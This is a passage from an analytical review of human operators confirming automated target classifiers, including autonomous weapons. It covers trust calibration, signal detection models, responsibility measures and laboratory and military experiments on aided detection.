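The table gives the errors on the balanced set for other trust ratios. The right-hand column is for a weak classifier with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.30, which give a d' of 1.05. The operator is the same throughout.

| Trust ratio | Errors, classifier right 90% of the time | Errors, classifier right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ignores the label) | 200 | 200 |
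| 0.25 | 140 | 188 |
| 0.5 | 103 | 179 |
| 1 (ideal) | 82 | 173 |
| 2 | 96 | 192 |
| 3 | 100 | 231 |
| Follows every label | 100 | 300 |

With the strong classifier, the danger is under-reliance, because below a ratio of about 0.53 the pair makes more errors than the classifier alone. Over-reliance makes too little use of the operator but never raises the pair's error rate above the classifier's, because an over-trusting operator overrides the classifier only on very strong evidence, and those overrides are mostly right.

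The pattern reverses with the weak classifier. Under-reliance adds few errors, and an operator who ignores the label altogether does as well as when working alone. Above a ratio of about 2.2, though, the pair makes more errors than the operator would alone.

An operator can become over-reliant without changing anything if the classifier becomes less accurate. If a new theatre or a new kind of camouflage cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the thresholds that were ideal at 90% now correspond to a trust ratio of 2.6. The pair then makes 215 errors, compared with 200 for the operator alone.

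Meyer and Kuchar find that when the two parties' abilities differ a lot, only a narrow range of trust ratios gives any benefit. They interpret the experiments as showing that operators give too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. Two other studies are consistent with the underweighting of good aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports the largest shortfall with the most reliable aids and the hardest tasks, and *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports that the same disuse was close to optimal when the aid was barely better than chance.

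When targets are rare, an operator who responds too little to the label engages too few objects, while one who responds too little to the rarity of targets engages too many. In the area with 50 targets, the ideal operator with a veto engages 29 targets and 9 civilian objects. An operator who makes only half the shift for the label engages 18 targets and two or three civilian objects. One who responds fully to the label but only half as much as they should to the rarity of targets (halving ln β, so that β starts at 4.4 instead of 19) engages 40 targets and 32 civilian objects. An operator with both faults engages 33 targets and 14 civilian objects and makes about 31 errors in all, against 30 for the ideal operator. A classifier and operator can therefore appear well tuned because the operator's two mistakes happen to cancel, and training that corrected only one of them would increase the errors.

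Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy of tending to agree with the aid makes the operator look more lenient after "target" and stricter after "not a target", so a shift in the right direction doesn't prove that the operator is moving a threshold.

The confirmation rates can distinguish the two accounts. When the operator can only veto nominations, the coin-flipper confirms 90% of correct nominations and 60% of false ones. Treating these as the hit and false alarm rates of a single detector gives a lenient c of −0.77 and a d' of 1.03. A sluggish operator whose errors are unrelated to the classifier's still has a d' of 1.68 on the nominations, because moving the threshold does not change sensitivity. A lower d' on nominations than when the operator works alone is therefore a sign of random deference, though it could also mean that the operator and classifier make similar errors.

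The difference matters for training, since practice at setting thresholds would not help someone who doesn't use their own evidence on many objects. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) found in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* that a mixture of the two strategies fitted their participants' data best.

### Confirmation as a second detection task

An operator who checks nominations has a detection task of their own, in which the signals are correct nominations and the noise is false ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this idea to anyone who receives a machine's recommendation. They assume that people whose answer matches the machine's keep it, so only disagreements matter. HR is the share of correct opposing advice that the person adopts, and FAR is the share of wrong opposing advice that the person adopts.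 With pH and pAI as the accuracies of the person and the machine, the pair's accuracy is

pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) × pAI × HR

The first term covers cases in which both are right. In the second, the person is right and stands firm against wrong advice, and in the third the person is wrong and gives way to correct advice. For the example on a balanced set this comes to

0.72 + 0.08 × (1 − FAR) + 0.18 × HR

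An operator who defers at random gives way equally often to good and bad advice. If the operator never gives way, the pair is right 80% of the time. Giving way half the time raises this to 85%, and always giving way raises it to the classifier's 90%.

The pair can exceed 90% accuracy only if the operator can tell correct advice from wrong advice. The ideal operator for the balanced set adopts 92% of correct opposing advice and 60% of wrong opposing advice, and the pair is right 91.8% of the time. An investigator who looked only at the classifier's errors would find this operator badly over-reliant, even though adopting wrong opposing advice more often than not is part of the best policy here.

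In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice. Applied to the example, these rates give an accuracy of 84.5%, better than the operator alone but well below the classifier. They correspond to a d' of only 0.43 for telling correct advice from wrong advice, and to a c of +0.63, indicating a strong tendency to stick with one's own answer.

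Correcting the stubbornness alone would recover nearly all of the loss. With the same d' of 0.43 and the best possible threshold, the operator would give way to 98% of correct advice and 95% of wrong advice. The pair would then make fewer errors than the classifier alone, but by less than one per thousand objects. A larger gain would require an operator who is better at telling the classifier's mistakes from its correct advice, and calibrating trust does not provide that ability.

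The equation weights all errors equally, so it is a poor guide when targets are rare. If the same stubborn operator had only a veto in the area with 50 targets, they would confirm 87% of correct nominations and 36% of false ones. The pair would engage 39 targets and 34 civilian objects, compared with 45 and 95 for the classifier alone. Stubbornness lowers accuracy in a balanced set but protects civilians here. A stricter classifier could also protect them without an operator, since one that engages 19 civilian objects still finds 35 targets.

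Berger and colleagues prefer to keep the two judgments separate and, when the first person and the machine disagree, to ask a second person who has not seen the machine's answer. In the equation, an independent tie-breaker who is right 80% of the time sides with correct advice at a rate of 0.8 and with wrong advice at a rate of 0.2, which brings the example pair to 92.8%. A single ideal operator cannot add as much, but the arrangement needs a second operator for a quarter of the objects, and the figure assumes that the machine and both people make unrelated errors. In their data, the tie-breakers sided with the machine in about half of the cases in which it was wrong, but the arrangement still beat advice-taking in all ten datasets.

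### When an override helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general condition for a pair to beat both its members. It applies to rules that can change the outcome only when the two disagree, which include all the random rules above. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the pair beats both if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

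The proof comes down to counting. The pair's answer differs from the machine's only where the person overrides it, so

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the machine + share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides

When the classifier is more accurate than the operator, a combined decision that outperforms the classifier also outperforms the operator. This argument does not require normal distributions or independent errors. When the operator is more accurate, the combined decision outperforms both only if the operator is right more often than wrong in the cases where they give way to the classifier.

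Records of past decisions make it easy to check whether overrides are right more often than wrong. In one of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, 12 radiologists classified knee scans with help from a simulated AI. Their overrides were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, and their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Overrides failed this test in all four studies in which the human and AI together did not outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a wider gap. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of overrides were mistakes. The more elaborate displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

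When targets are rare, the condition is so easy to meet that meeting it is little evidence of the operator's skill. The lenient example classifier nominates 95 civilian objects and 45 targets, so an operator who rejected nominations at random would be right in 68% of overrides. The pair would be more accurate than either member but less accurate than a policy of never engaging anything.

It also leaves out operators who abandon an answer they share with the machine. That is quite likely in targeting, because someone may think an object is probably a target and still decline to authorise an attack on it. Campagner and colleagues cover such cases with a stricter condition, which requires the surplus of right overrides to exceed the number of shared right answers that the person changes to wrong ones, minus the number of shared wrong answers that the person corrects.

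### Loosening the classifier because a person will check

All of these operators received nominations from a classifier with a fixed threshold. Suppose instead that designers, counting on the operator's check, loosen the threshold so that the hit rate is 0.97 and the false alarm rate is 0.25, while d' is still 2.56. The operator trusts the system and confirms 98% of correct nominations and 80% of false ones.

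| Arrangement | Nominations to check | Targets engaged (of 50) | Civilian objects engaged (of 950) | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier alone | none | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| Original classifier, trusting operator | 140 | 44 | 76 | 63% |
| Loosened classifier, trusting operator | 286 | 48 | 190 | 80% |

With an operator checking it, the loosened system engages about three more targets than the original classifier alone, but it also engages twice as many civilian objects, an increase of 95. Compared with the original classifier and the same operator, it engages 114 more civilian objects. The operator also has twice as many objects to check, which in practice is unlikely to make the checking more careful.

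To bring the number of civilian objects engaged back to 95, the operator would have to confirm no more than 40% of false nominations. This operator's confirmation rates correspond to a d' of 1.21 for telling correct nominations from false ones, so becoming strict enough to reach 40% would also reduce confirmations of correct nominations to 83%. The pair would then engage 40 targets and 95 civilian objects, while the original classifier finds 45 targets for the same number of civilian objects. To keep confirming 98% of correct nominations while confirming only 40% of false ones, the operator would need a d' of 2.3.

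Holding the 80% fixed may make the loosened design look slightly worse than it is. The extra false nominations have lower scores than the original ones, so if the operator has roughly the same information as the classifier, many of them should be easier to reject. But a more lenient classifier's label is weaker evidence, and an operator who doesn't know that the designers have moved the threshold has no reason to trust it less. Confirmation rates from the original system don't show how far these two effects offset each other, so this has to be measured on the loosened system.

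This example does not require anyone to be careless. The designers rely on the operator to remove false nominations, and the operator relies on the classifier to make few of them. Testing the classifier or the operator alone would give the same d' as before.

### How much of the outcome the operator determines

A confirmation step can also fail by leaving the person with hardly any effect on what happens. Douer and Meyer built their responsibility quantification model, ResQu, to measure this effect. In their model of an autonomous weapon, Y is the classifier's label and Z is the outcome, engaged or not:

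responsibility = entropy(Z, given Y) / entropy(Z)

Douer and Meyer measure the operator's responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty about the engagement that remains once the label is known. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is the sum of −p × log2(p) over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a near certainty has an entropy close to 0. Responsibility is 0 if the label determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is unrelated to the label.

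Douer and Meyer (2019) work through an example in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. A person with a d' of 1 sorts factory items, 40% of them defective, with the help of a red or green light that has a d' of 2.3. An ideal person would reject 98% of items that get a red light and 1% of those that get a green one. The entropy of the decision is 0.98 before the light comes on and averages 0.12 afterwards. The person's responsibility is therefore 12%, although they make every decision.

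Real participants had a measured responsibility of 46%. Their thresholds after the two lights were 2.0 standard deviations apart, compared with an ideal of 3.9, which gives a trust ratio of about 0.5. A shift of that size predicts a d' of about 2.1 for the pair. The observed d' was 2.0, lower than the 2.3 of the light alone. Participants influenced the outcomes more than an ideal operator would have, and this made the results worse.

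Responsibility in this sense measures how much the operator influences the outcome, whether for better or worse. An operator who ignored the classifier and tossed a coin for every object would score 100%. In the loosened-threshold example, the trusting operator's responsibility rises from 16% with the original classifier to 24% with the loosened one, while the number of civilian objects engaged rises from 76 to 190. A high score is therefore no evidence that the operator is protecting anyone. A very low score is more informative, since it means the outcome would have been almost the same without an operator.

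The responsibility score also depends on how common targets are. In the running example, the ideal full-choice operator has a responsibility of 27% in the balanced set and 51% in the area with rare targets, even though the classifier and the operator's eyesight are the same in both. Responsibility is higher where targets are rare because a nomination there leaves much more doubt for the operator to resolve.

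Douer and Meyer calculate that when 20% of cases are targets and the operator and designers assign the same costs to errors, the operator's responsibility falls below 20% once the machine's d' is more than double the operator's. It is close to zero when the machine's d' is more than three times the operator's. Responsibility is higher when the two sides disagree about costs, because an operator with other priorities has reason to overrule even a very good classifier. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, responsibility rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the two sides' β values differ more than tenfold.

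The model gives the same score to a weapon that fires only with approval and one that fires unless the operator aborts, because it leaves out time. This is a serious omission, since an operator with a few seconds to react may have no chance to abort. Like the formulas for the ideal operator, the model also assumes that the operator's evidence is unrelated to the classifier's and that the operator uses both perfectly. Douer and Meyer nevertheless conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, and their calculations support this when the classifier is much better than the operator.

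An average over many objects cannot show who determined a particular strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add measures for a single past decision. One measures whether the operator's final estimate was closer to the estimate implied by the machine's information alone or to the one implied by the operator's own observations. Another measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the operator knew at the time.

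## Laboratory tests with simple detection tasks

The models in the last two sections predict different results for the same operator and aid. If the operator has a d' of 2.2 and the aid a d' of 3, their joint d' is 3.7 if they fully share their evidence, 3.4 if the operator makes ideal use of a yes-or-no label, and about 2.5 if they settle every disagreement by a coin flip. An experimenter who knows how well each performs alone can see which prediction is closest to their joint performance. The cleanest tests use tasks that need no expertise and an aid built to have a known d'.

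### Orange and blue dots

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments of this kind at Flinders University in Australia. Participants looked at squares filled with random blue and orange pixels and decided which colour was more common. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being orange in an orange image and a 48% chance in a blue image. The cover story was that participants were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral. In the analysis, orange images count as the targets.

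The computer simulated the aid by drawing a score for each image from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean was 1.5 for orange images and −1.5 for blue ones, and the aid labelled an image "orange" if its score was above zero. This gave the aid a d' of 3 and made it right 93% of the time. The scores did not depend on how hard each image was to judge, so the aid's mistakes were independent of the participant's.

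The experimenters told participants how accurate the aid was and that they could disagree with it. The aid's label appeared for one second, and then the image stayed on the screen until the participant answered. A message then gave the result. After practice, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and the order of the two blocks varied between participants. In Experiments 1 and 3, each label came with a number, as in "Aid judges: Orange 2.14", and higher numbers meant the aid was more likely to be right. In Experiment 2, participants saw only the label. In Experiment 3, they also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each wrong one.

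The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants. Bartlett and McCarley dropped four people from Experiment 1 and one from Experiment 2 whose d' was below 0.5 when working alone. Including them did not change the pattern of results.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors per 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, alone | 0.82 | 0.14 | 16 |
| Experiment 1, with aid | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |
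| Experiment 2, alone | 0.83 | 0.13 | 15 |
| Experiment 2, with aid | 0.89 | 0.08 | 9.5 |
| Experiment 3, alone | 0.82 | 0.14 | 16 |
| Experiment 3, with aid | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Aid alone | 0.93 | 0.07 | 7 |

The aid raised d' by an average of 0.48 in Experiment 1, 0.55 in Experiment 2 and 0.58 in Experiment 3. But participants would have made about three fewer errors per 100 images if they had copied the aid's answer every time.

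The next table gives the d' that each of the seven models predicted minus the d' that participants reached. A positive figure means that participants did worse than the model predicted.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full sharing of evidence, best weights | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Full sharing of evidence, equal weights | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
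| Ideal threshold shift after each label | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Either-yes rule | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Best-decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

The aid was much better than the average participant, so best-decides mostly means copying the aid. Bartlett and McCarley call a difference credible when its 95% interval excludes zero. By that standard, participants did worse than best-decides in Experiments 1 and 2. In Experiment 3 the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.49, just short of credible. Across all three experiments combined, participants fell short of best-decides by 0.29, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.41.

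Probability matching came closest, with a prediction 0.11 too high in the combined data (interval −0.01 to 0.22). Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use this model to estimate roughly how well a person will do with an aid before building it.

### What the participants were doing

Probability matching seems to have predicted the right d' for the wrong reasons. Participants were more lenient after the label "orange" and stricter after "blue", and their c differed by 1.26 to 1.33 between the two cases. Someone using probability matching would follow a 93% reliable aid 93% of the time and so agree with it almost always, which would put their c about 1.4 further out in each direction than participants' c. Ideal thresholds would lie about 0.7 further out, and a coin-flipper's about 0.2. All seven models predicted thresholds further from the middle than the ones participants used.

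Participants relied on the aid slightly less than the coin-flip model would, yet they outperformed that model by 0.27. People who defer at random to a better partner do worse when they defer less. So participants probably chose when to defer, at least in part, and kept to their own judgment when their evidence was strong. These are group averages, though, and a few unusual participants could distort them.

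Bartlett and McCarley also fitted two more flexible models. In one, participants can move their thresholds by any amount, and in the other, each participant defers at a fixed rate that can take any value. The two fitted equally well, but the deferral model did so only with participants' rates of deference spread evenly from 0 to 1, which would mean that people had no common tendency. Bartlett and McCarley thought this implausible and preferred the threshold model, in which nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

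In that account, c was −0.54 after "orange" and +0.60 after "blue", while the ideal values were −1.19 and +1.19. Participants therefore moved their thresholds 48% of the ideal distance, a trust ratio of about 0.5. The factory-inspection participants whose responsibility Douer and Meyer measured had the same ratio.

Moving the threshold half as far as needed explains only part of the shortfall. By the contingent criterion formulas, a person with a d' of 2.2 and these two thresholds would reach a joint d' of about 3.0, matching the aid, but the participants averaged about 2.7. Differences between people explain some of this gap, because people who barely move the threshold lose more than people who move it the full distance gain. The rest of the gap suggests that there is a second fault.

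Tikhomirov and colleagues looked for one in 2023. Their participants read numbers instead of judging colours, and decided whether each reading came from a signal or from noise. This task suits the question because the experimenter knows exactly how strong the evidence was on every trial. One group had an easier version than the other. The two versions differed in their average readings according to the published abstract, but in the spread of their readings according to the team's 2022 preprint. Either difference would change d'. The mixture that fitted their data best contains a second fault of this kind, because in it people sometimes just accept the aid's answer.

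### Numbers, confidence ratings and words

In Experiments 1 and 3, participants who saw the numbers gained no more from the aid than those who did not, although an ideal user of the numbers would have reached a d' about 0.3 higher than an ideal user of the bare label.

The comparison between experiments is not very precise. Participants gained 0.07 more d' from the bare label in Experiment 2 than from the numbers in Experiment 1, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.41, so the numbers might still have been worth up to 0.27 more than the label. Stronger evidence is that all three groups were far from the optimum. Even participants with the numbers had a d' about 0.7 lower than a perfect user of the label alone.

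Weighting the numbers perfectly would have been difficult, because it requires knowing how one's own impressions vary, how the aid's numbers vary and which is more reliable. But Bartlett and McCarley point out that a rough rule would have been enough, such as following the aid when its number is high and deciding for oneself otherwise. A participant with a d' of 2.2 who followed the aid whenever its number was above 0.6 would have had to judge only one image in six and would have made about four errors per 100 images. Someone who used the bare label perfectly would have made nearly five, and the real participants made ten.

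The experimenters had explained only that higher numbers were more reliable, so the format might have been to blame. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested this possibility in three further experiments with the dot images and a 93% reliable aid. In the first two, the aid's label came with a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, the label came with the aid's confidence in words, with or without a visual display of that confidence. Participants did about equally well with every format, and their results again matched some of the least efficient models. Bartlett and McCarley concluded that changing the format of such cues is unlikely to improve performance dramatically.

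These results weaken the argument that showing a weapon's operator the classifier's confidence will make the confirmation step effective. People in these experiments had the aid's score but did not use it. They may have been saving effort, as Bartlett and McCarley suggest. Training in a rule like the one above might change that, but these experiments did not test it.

McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than a person working with an automated aid that had a d' of 3 and indicated its certainty.

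### Better aids and harder tasks

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by the same two researchers, participants worked alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 60% aid did not improve their performance. The 85% and 96% aids did, but participants fell further short of the optimum as the aid got better.

Most of this follows from how much performance can be lost. The table gives the errors per 100 cases that the contingent criterion model predicts, not those observed in the experiment, for an operator with a d' of 2.2 and each of the three aids.

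| Aid is right | Aid alone | Operator ignores the aid | Threshold moves half the ideal distance | Ideal operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 40 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| 85% of the time | 15 | 13.6 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| 96% of the time | 4 | 13.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

An operator who ignores the 60% aid performs almost ideally, but one who ignores the 96% aid makes more than ten extra errors per 100. The operator in the fourth column, who only partly uses the aid, does better than either the aid or the operator alone when the aid is right 85% of the time, but worse than the aid alone when it is right 96% of the time.

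Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley varied difficulty as well as reliability in *Leaving money on the table*, which appeared online in November 2025. Each of the 127 participants worked at one level of difficulty and one level of reliability. The researchers compared performance with that of an ideal operator using a yes-or-no aid, and they give the formulas in the online supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. Every group performed below this benchmark, and the researchers describe the loss of accuracy as substantial.

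People who find a task harder should move their thresholds further, which would explain why the shortfall was largest with the hardest task. With a 93% reliable aid, an operator with a d' of 2.2 should move c by 1.2 in each direction, and one with a d' of 1 should move it by 2.6. If both move it by only 0.57, the better operator makes about two more errors per 100 than with the ideal shift, and the worse one makes about ten more. The four researchers also conclude that people fail to rely more on the aid when it is better or when they need it more. This applies to an operator viewing a blurred image at long range with a classifier that copes well with blur.

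Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, varied the same two things but measured speed as well as accuracy. Thirty-six students in Taiwan decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or to an ellipse. They did this alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with an uninformative aid that was right 50% of the time. Each student made 1,200 judgments over three sessions and learned the result after each one.

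Zhang and colleagues compared response times using a ratio that equals 1 when the aid does not change how efficiently people process the shape and is above 1 when it helps. With correct advice the ratio was generally about 1, so the advice did not make people process the shape faster, although they did benefit from it on the difficult shapes. The uninformative aid slowed correct answers compared with no aid. In a second experiment, three kinds of aid appeared in random order. People's responses then depended less on how reliable each kind was and more on whether the particular piece of advice was right. An operator who receives nominations from several classifiers of different quality may likewise be less influenced by how reliable each one is.

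Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students, whom they judged not to be engaging with the task because, on difficult shapes, they were right less than half the time when the good aid was wrong. But an ideal operator who is right less than about 81% of the time alone would also fail that test, because the best policy with an 82% reliable aid is then to accept most of its wrong advice. Such an exclusion can bias the results by removing the people who relied on the aid most, whether from laziness or because it was the best policy.

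### Knowing the result

Participants in all three dot experiments were told after every answer whether they were right. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested the effect of this feedback in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Eighty students in Tel Aviv sorted products as intact or faulty by the length of a bar on the screen. Half of the products were faulty. Half of the students worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half with one that was right 70% of the time. Everyone received feedback during training, but only half of each group received it in the main blocks.

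Working alone, the students had a d' of 1.79, between the weak aid's 1.05 and the strong aid's 2.6. The last column gives the ideal for a yes-or-no aid, calculated with the formulas above.

| Aid | Joint d' with feedback | Joint d' without feedback | Ideal operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right 90% of the time | 2.48 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Right 70% of the time | 1.61 | 1.60 | 2.0 |

Without feedback, the strong aid gave no significant improvement over working alone. With feedback, students nearly matched the aid. The weak aid made students worse than they were alone, and feedback didn't help. Wiczorek and Meyer say that these students should have ignored the weak aid because it could not raise their sensitivity. But according to signal detection theory, even a 70% reliable aid should have raised their sensitivity from 1.79 to about 2.0 if its errors were independent of the students'.

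Thresholds that move too little cannot explain that loss. Students with the weak aid and feedback moved their thresholds a total of 1.1 after the aid's labels, slightly more than the ideal 0.95. Students with the strong aid and feedback moved theirs by 2.3, close to the ideal 2.45, but were still about 0.35 short of the ideal d'. When thresholds move about the right distance and the joint d' is still too low, people are probably accepting some labels without using their own evidence, or their thresholds vary from case to case. Differences between students account for part of the loss. Tiredness may also contribute, because the unaided block came first and was much shorter.

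The results also suggest that probability matching works as a rule of thumb only when the aid is good and the person gets continuing feedback. For the strong aid, it predicts a joint d' of 2.47, almost exactly what students reached with feedback. Without feedback, they did worse than the coin-flip prediction of 2.14. For the weak aid, probability matching predicts 1.25, but students did considerably better, at 1.6.

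Wiczorek and Meyer expected people to rely on the aid when they trusted it more than themselves, but the students' confidence in their own ability did not predict how much they relied on it. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied more on its "pass" labels and had a higher joint d', but both correlations were modest, at about 0.3. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat working with the aid as teamwork, so they follow some of a bad aid's advice and contribute some judgment of their own even when the aid is better. If so, telling operators that the decision is theirs might encourage them to overrule a good classifier more often.

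### From the dot task to targeting

The dot task isolates the step of combining two judgments. Participants knew how accurate the aid was, saw its label clearly, had unlimited time and learned the result after each trial. A misleading test report, a confusing screen or a lack of time therefore can't explain their shortfall. Targeting differs in several of these respects, and the differences do not all affect the results in the same direction.

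Because the aid's errors were independent of the participants', the laboratory pairs probably look better than targeting pairs would. If the correlation between the two parties' evidence were 0.5, the ideal d' for an operator at 2.2 and an aid at 3 would fall from 3.7 to 3.1. The participants' shortfall from the optimum would then look smaller, but an operator could also add much less. The gain of 0.5 over working alone therefore can't be used to predict what a person watching the classifier's own video feed would gain.

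Balanced images and equal costs matter more, because they can reverse the meaning of a result. With the thresholds from the dot experiments and a d' of 2.2, an operator confirms 95% of correct nominations and 29% of false ones. On a balanced set the ideal operator confirms 54% of false nominations, so the participants were too strict. In the area with 50 targets and 950 civilian objects, the same aid nominates 47 targets and 63 civilian objects, and the operator, with the same thresholds, confirms 44 of the targets and 18 of the civilian objects. The ideal operator would confirm 39 targets and 7 civilian objects. The thresholds that were too strict in the laboratory are therefore too lenient in the field, even without extra weight on civilian harm. Real operators would adjust somewhat to the rarity of targets, but an experiment in which half the images are targets cannot measure how much.

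Participants could also overrule the aid in both directions. In Experiments 1 and 3 they called 10% of blue images orange, while the aid mislabelled only 7% of them. Even if they had accepted every one of its wrong "orange" labels, about a third of their false alarms must have come from rejecting a correct "blue". An operator who can only veto cannot make that mistake, so the measured false alarm rate overestimates the rate for a veto-only weapon. Such an operator can still reject a correct "orange" and miss a real target.

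Feedback and known reliability make the pairs perform better in the laboratory than they would in the field. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment lost most of the benefit of a good aid when feedback stopped, even though they had just finished 80 training trials with it. An operator who confirms a strike may wait days for an assessment of what was hit, and seldom learns whether a rejected nomination was a real target.

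The effect of experience is harder to predict. Each participant in the dot experiments saw only about seven wrong labels in the test block, which gave them little to learn from. Schuler and Yang followed 41 people who tracked a moving object while an imperfect aid helped them detect threats. Over the four quarters of the session, people followed the aid more and scored better, and a significant number settled on an extreme strategy for using it. Longer practice may therefore reduce the under-reliance seen in short sessions, but in a confirmation step it may also lead operators to approve nearly everything.

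Using students probably matters less than it seems. The University of Adelaide's page *Dr Megan Bartlett* lists a 2024 conference paper with McCarley titled *Experts and Non-Experts Use Diagnostic Aids Inefficiently*. The page also shows that much of this evidence comes from one small group of researchers, although the Tel Aviv experiment found the same shortfall with a different task and different software. The low stakes in these experiments are a more serious difference from strike decisions. Wiczorek and Meyer cite earlier work in which people did more of a task themselves as the risk rose, which would mean that operators overrule a good classifier more often. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure makes people rely on automation more. A strike decision can involve both high risk and time pressure.

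The task is also unusually simple, since participants answer one question about one image and don't need to search. In Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* (2022), people used a 93% reliable aid in simulated baggage screening. They did far worse than the dot participants, and their performance was closest to the coin-flip model.

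## Experiments with target imagery and combat identification

Military researchers have tested aided detection on radar images, infrared pictures and simulated battlefields since at least 1980. These experiments resemble a confirmation step more closely than the dot task does, because people have to search a scene or decide whether to shoot. Most compare people with and without an aid, and don't report how well the aid performs alone. Among the experiments below, only a 2023 study of hostile ships reports scores for both the aid alone and the person and aid together. A few others fix some of the aid's error rates by design, which allows a partial comparison.

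### A missile launcher and four cue boxes

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports a test of an aid for finding mobile missile launchers, a task at which American aircrews had failed in the 1991 Gulf War. The images came from a modified F-15 fighter radar flown over a test range in Florida. Every image contained a Scud launcher, a truck with several of the same features, and a smaller communications van.

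Twelve observers clicked where they thought the launcher was and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Each judged 180 images with four cue boxes and the same 180 without them. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in similar experiments. The aid drew its boxes around the clusters of pixels that stood out most from their surroundings. Its designers had planned a further stage to classify the clusters but had too few images to train it, so a box marked only a bright spot.

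Observers found the launcher in 79% of images both with and without the boxes, at almost the same speed. See and colleagues converted both percentages to a d' of 1.8, assuming that observers were choosing among the three vehicles. This d' is for picking one place out of several, so it isn't comparable with the yes-or-no values in the running example. Confidence was the only measure that rose overall, from 4.1 to 4.4.

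The next table gives the percentage of images in which observers found the launcher, broken down by what the boxes marked and how cluttered the site was.

| What the four boxes marked | Open ground | Edge of a wood | Scattered pines | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No boxes shown | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Background only | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck, plus background | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
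| All three vehicles, plus background | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

See and colleagues conclude that an aid whose cues are all false is worse than no aid, since 71% is significantly below 79%. The corresponding drop in d', from 1.8 to 1.6, was not significant. The 71% also covers only the third of the images on which the aid failed, while the 79% is an average over all the images. The images on which the aid failed may be harder for people too, because an aid that marks bright clusters probably fails where the vehicles stand out least.

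Results from the open site suggest that the images do differ. Observers there found every launcher when all the boxes were wrong but only 86% when all three vehicles had a box, which is hard to explain as an effect of the boxes. A fair comparison would use unaided performance on the same third of the images. The observers had judged those images without boxes, but See and colleagues do not report that result separately.

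At the site with scattered pines, observers were right 53% of the time when boxes marked the launcher and the similar truck, and 63% of the time without boxes. Yet they rated their confidence higher with boxes, at 4.3 compared with 3.1. The images differ here too, but a box on a vehicle seems to have reassured observers that they had found the right one. See and colleagues count higher confidence as a benefit of the aid, but it could do harm in a confirmation step, because a commander may treat the operator's certainty as evidence.

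The aid performed worse than the observers. It put a box on the launcher in only two-thirds of the images, so someone who chose only among the boxes could have been right at most 67% of the time. Performance without the aid is therefore the right benchmark here, and observers did no better with the aid. The experiment doesn't test the other half of the confirmation problem, rejecting a scene that has no launcher, because every image contained one.

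### How many false cues people can absorb

The result fits a 1986 study by Jauer, Quinn, Hockenberger and Eggleston, which See and colleagues describe. The study simulated an aircrew's search of radar images with an automatic screener. The probability of designating the right target was 0.67 both without the screener and when the screener added three false cues to each image. It was 0.90 with one false cue and 0.93 with no false cues. The 1997 aid put at least three of its four boxes on something other than the launcher, so one would have expected no gain from the earlier results.

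The summary of the 1986 study does not give the screener's hit rate, so the 0.93 cannot be compared with the screener's performance alone. If the screener marked every target and nothing else, crews who accepted all its cues would have scored 1.00.

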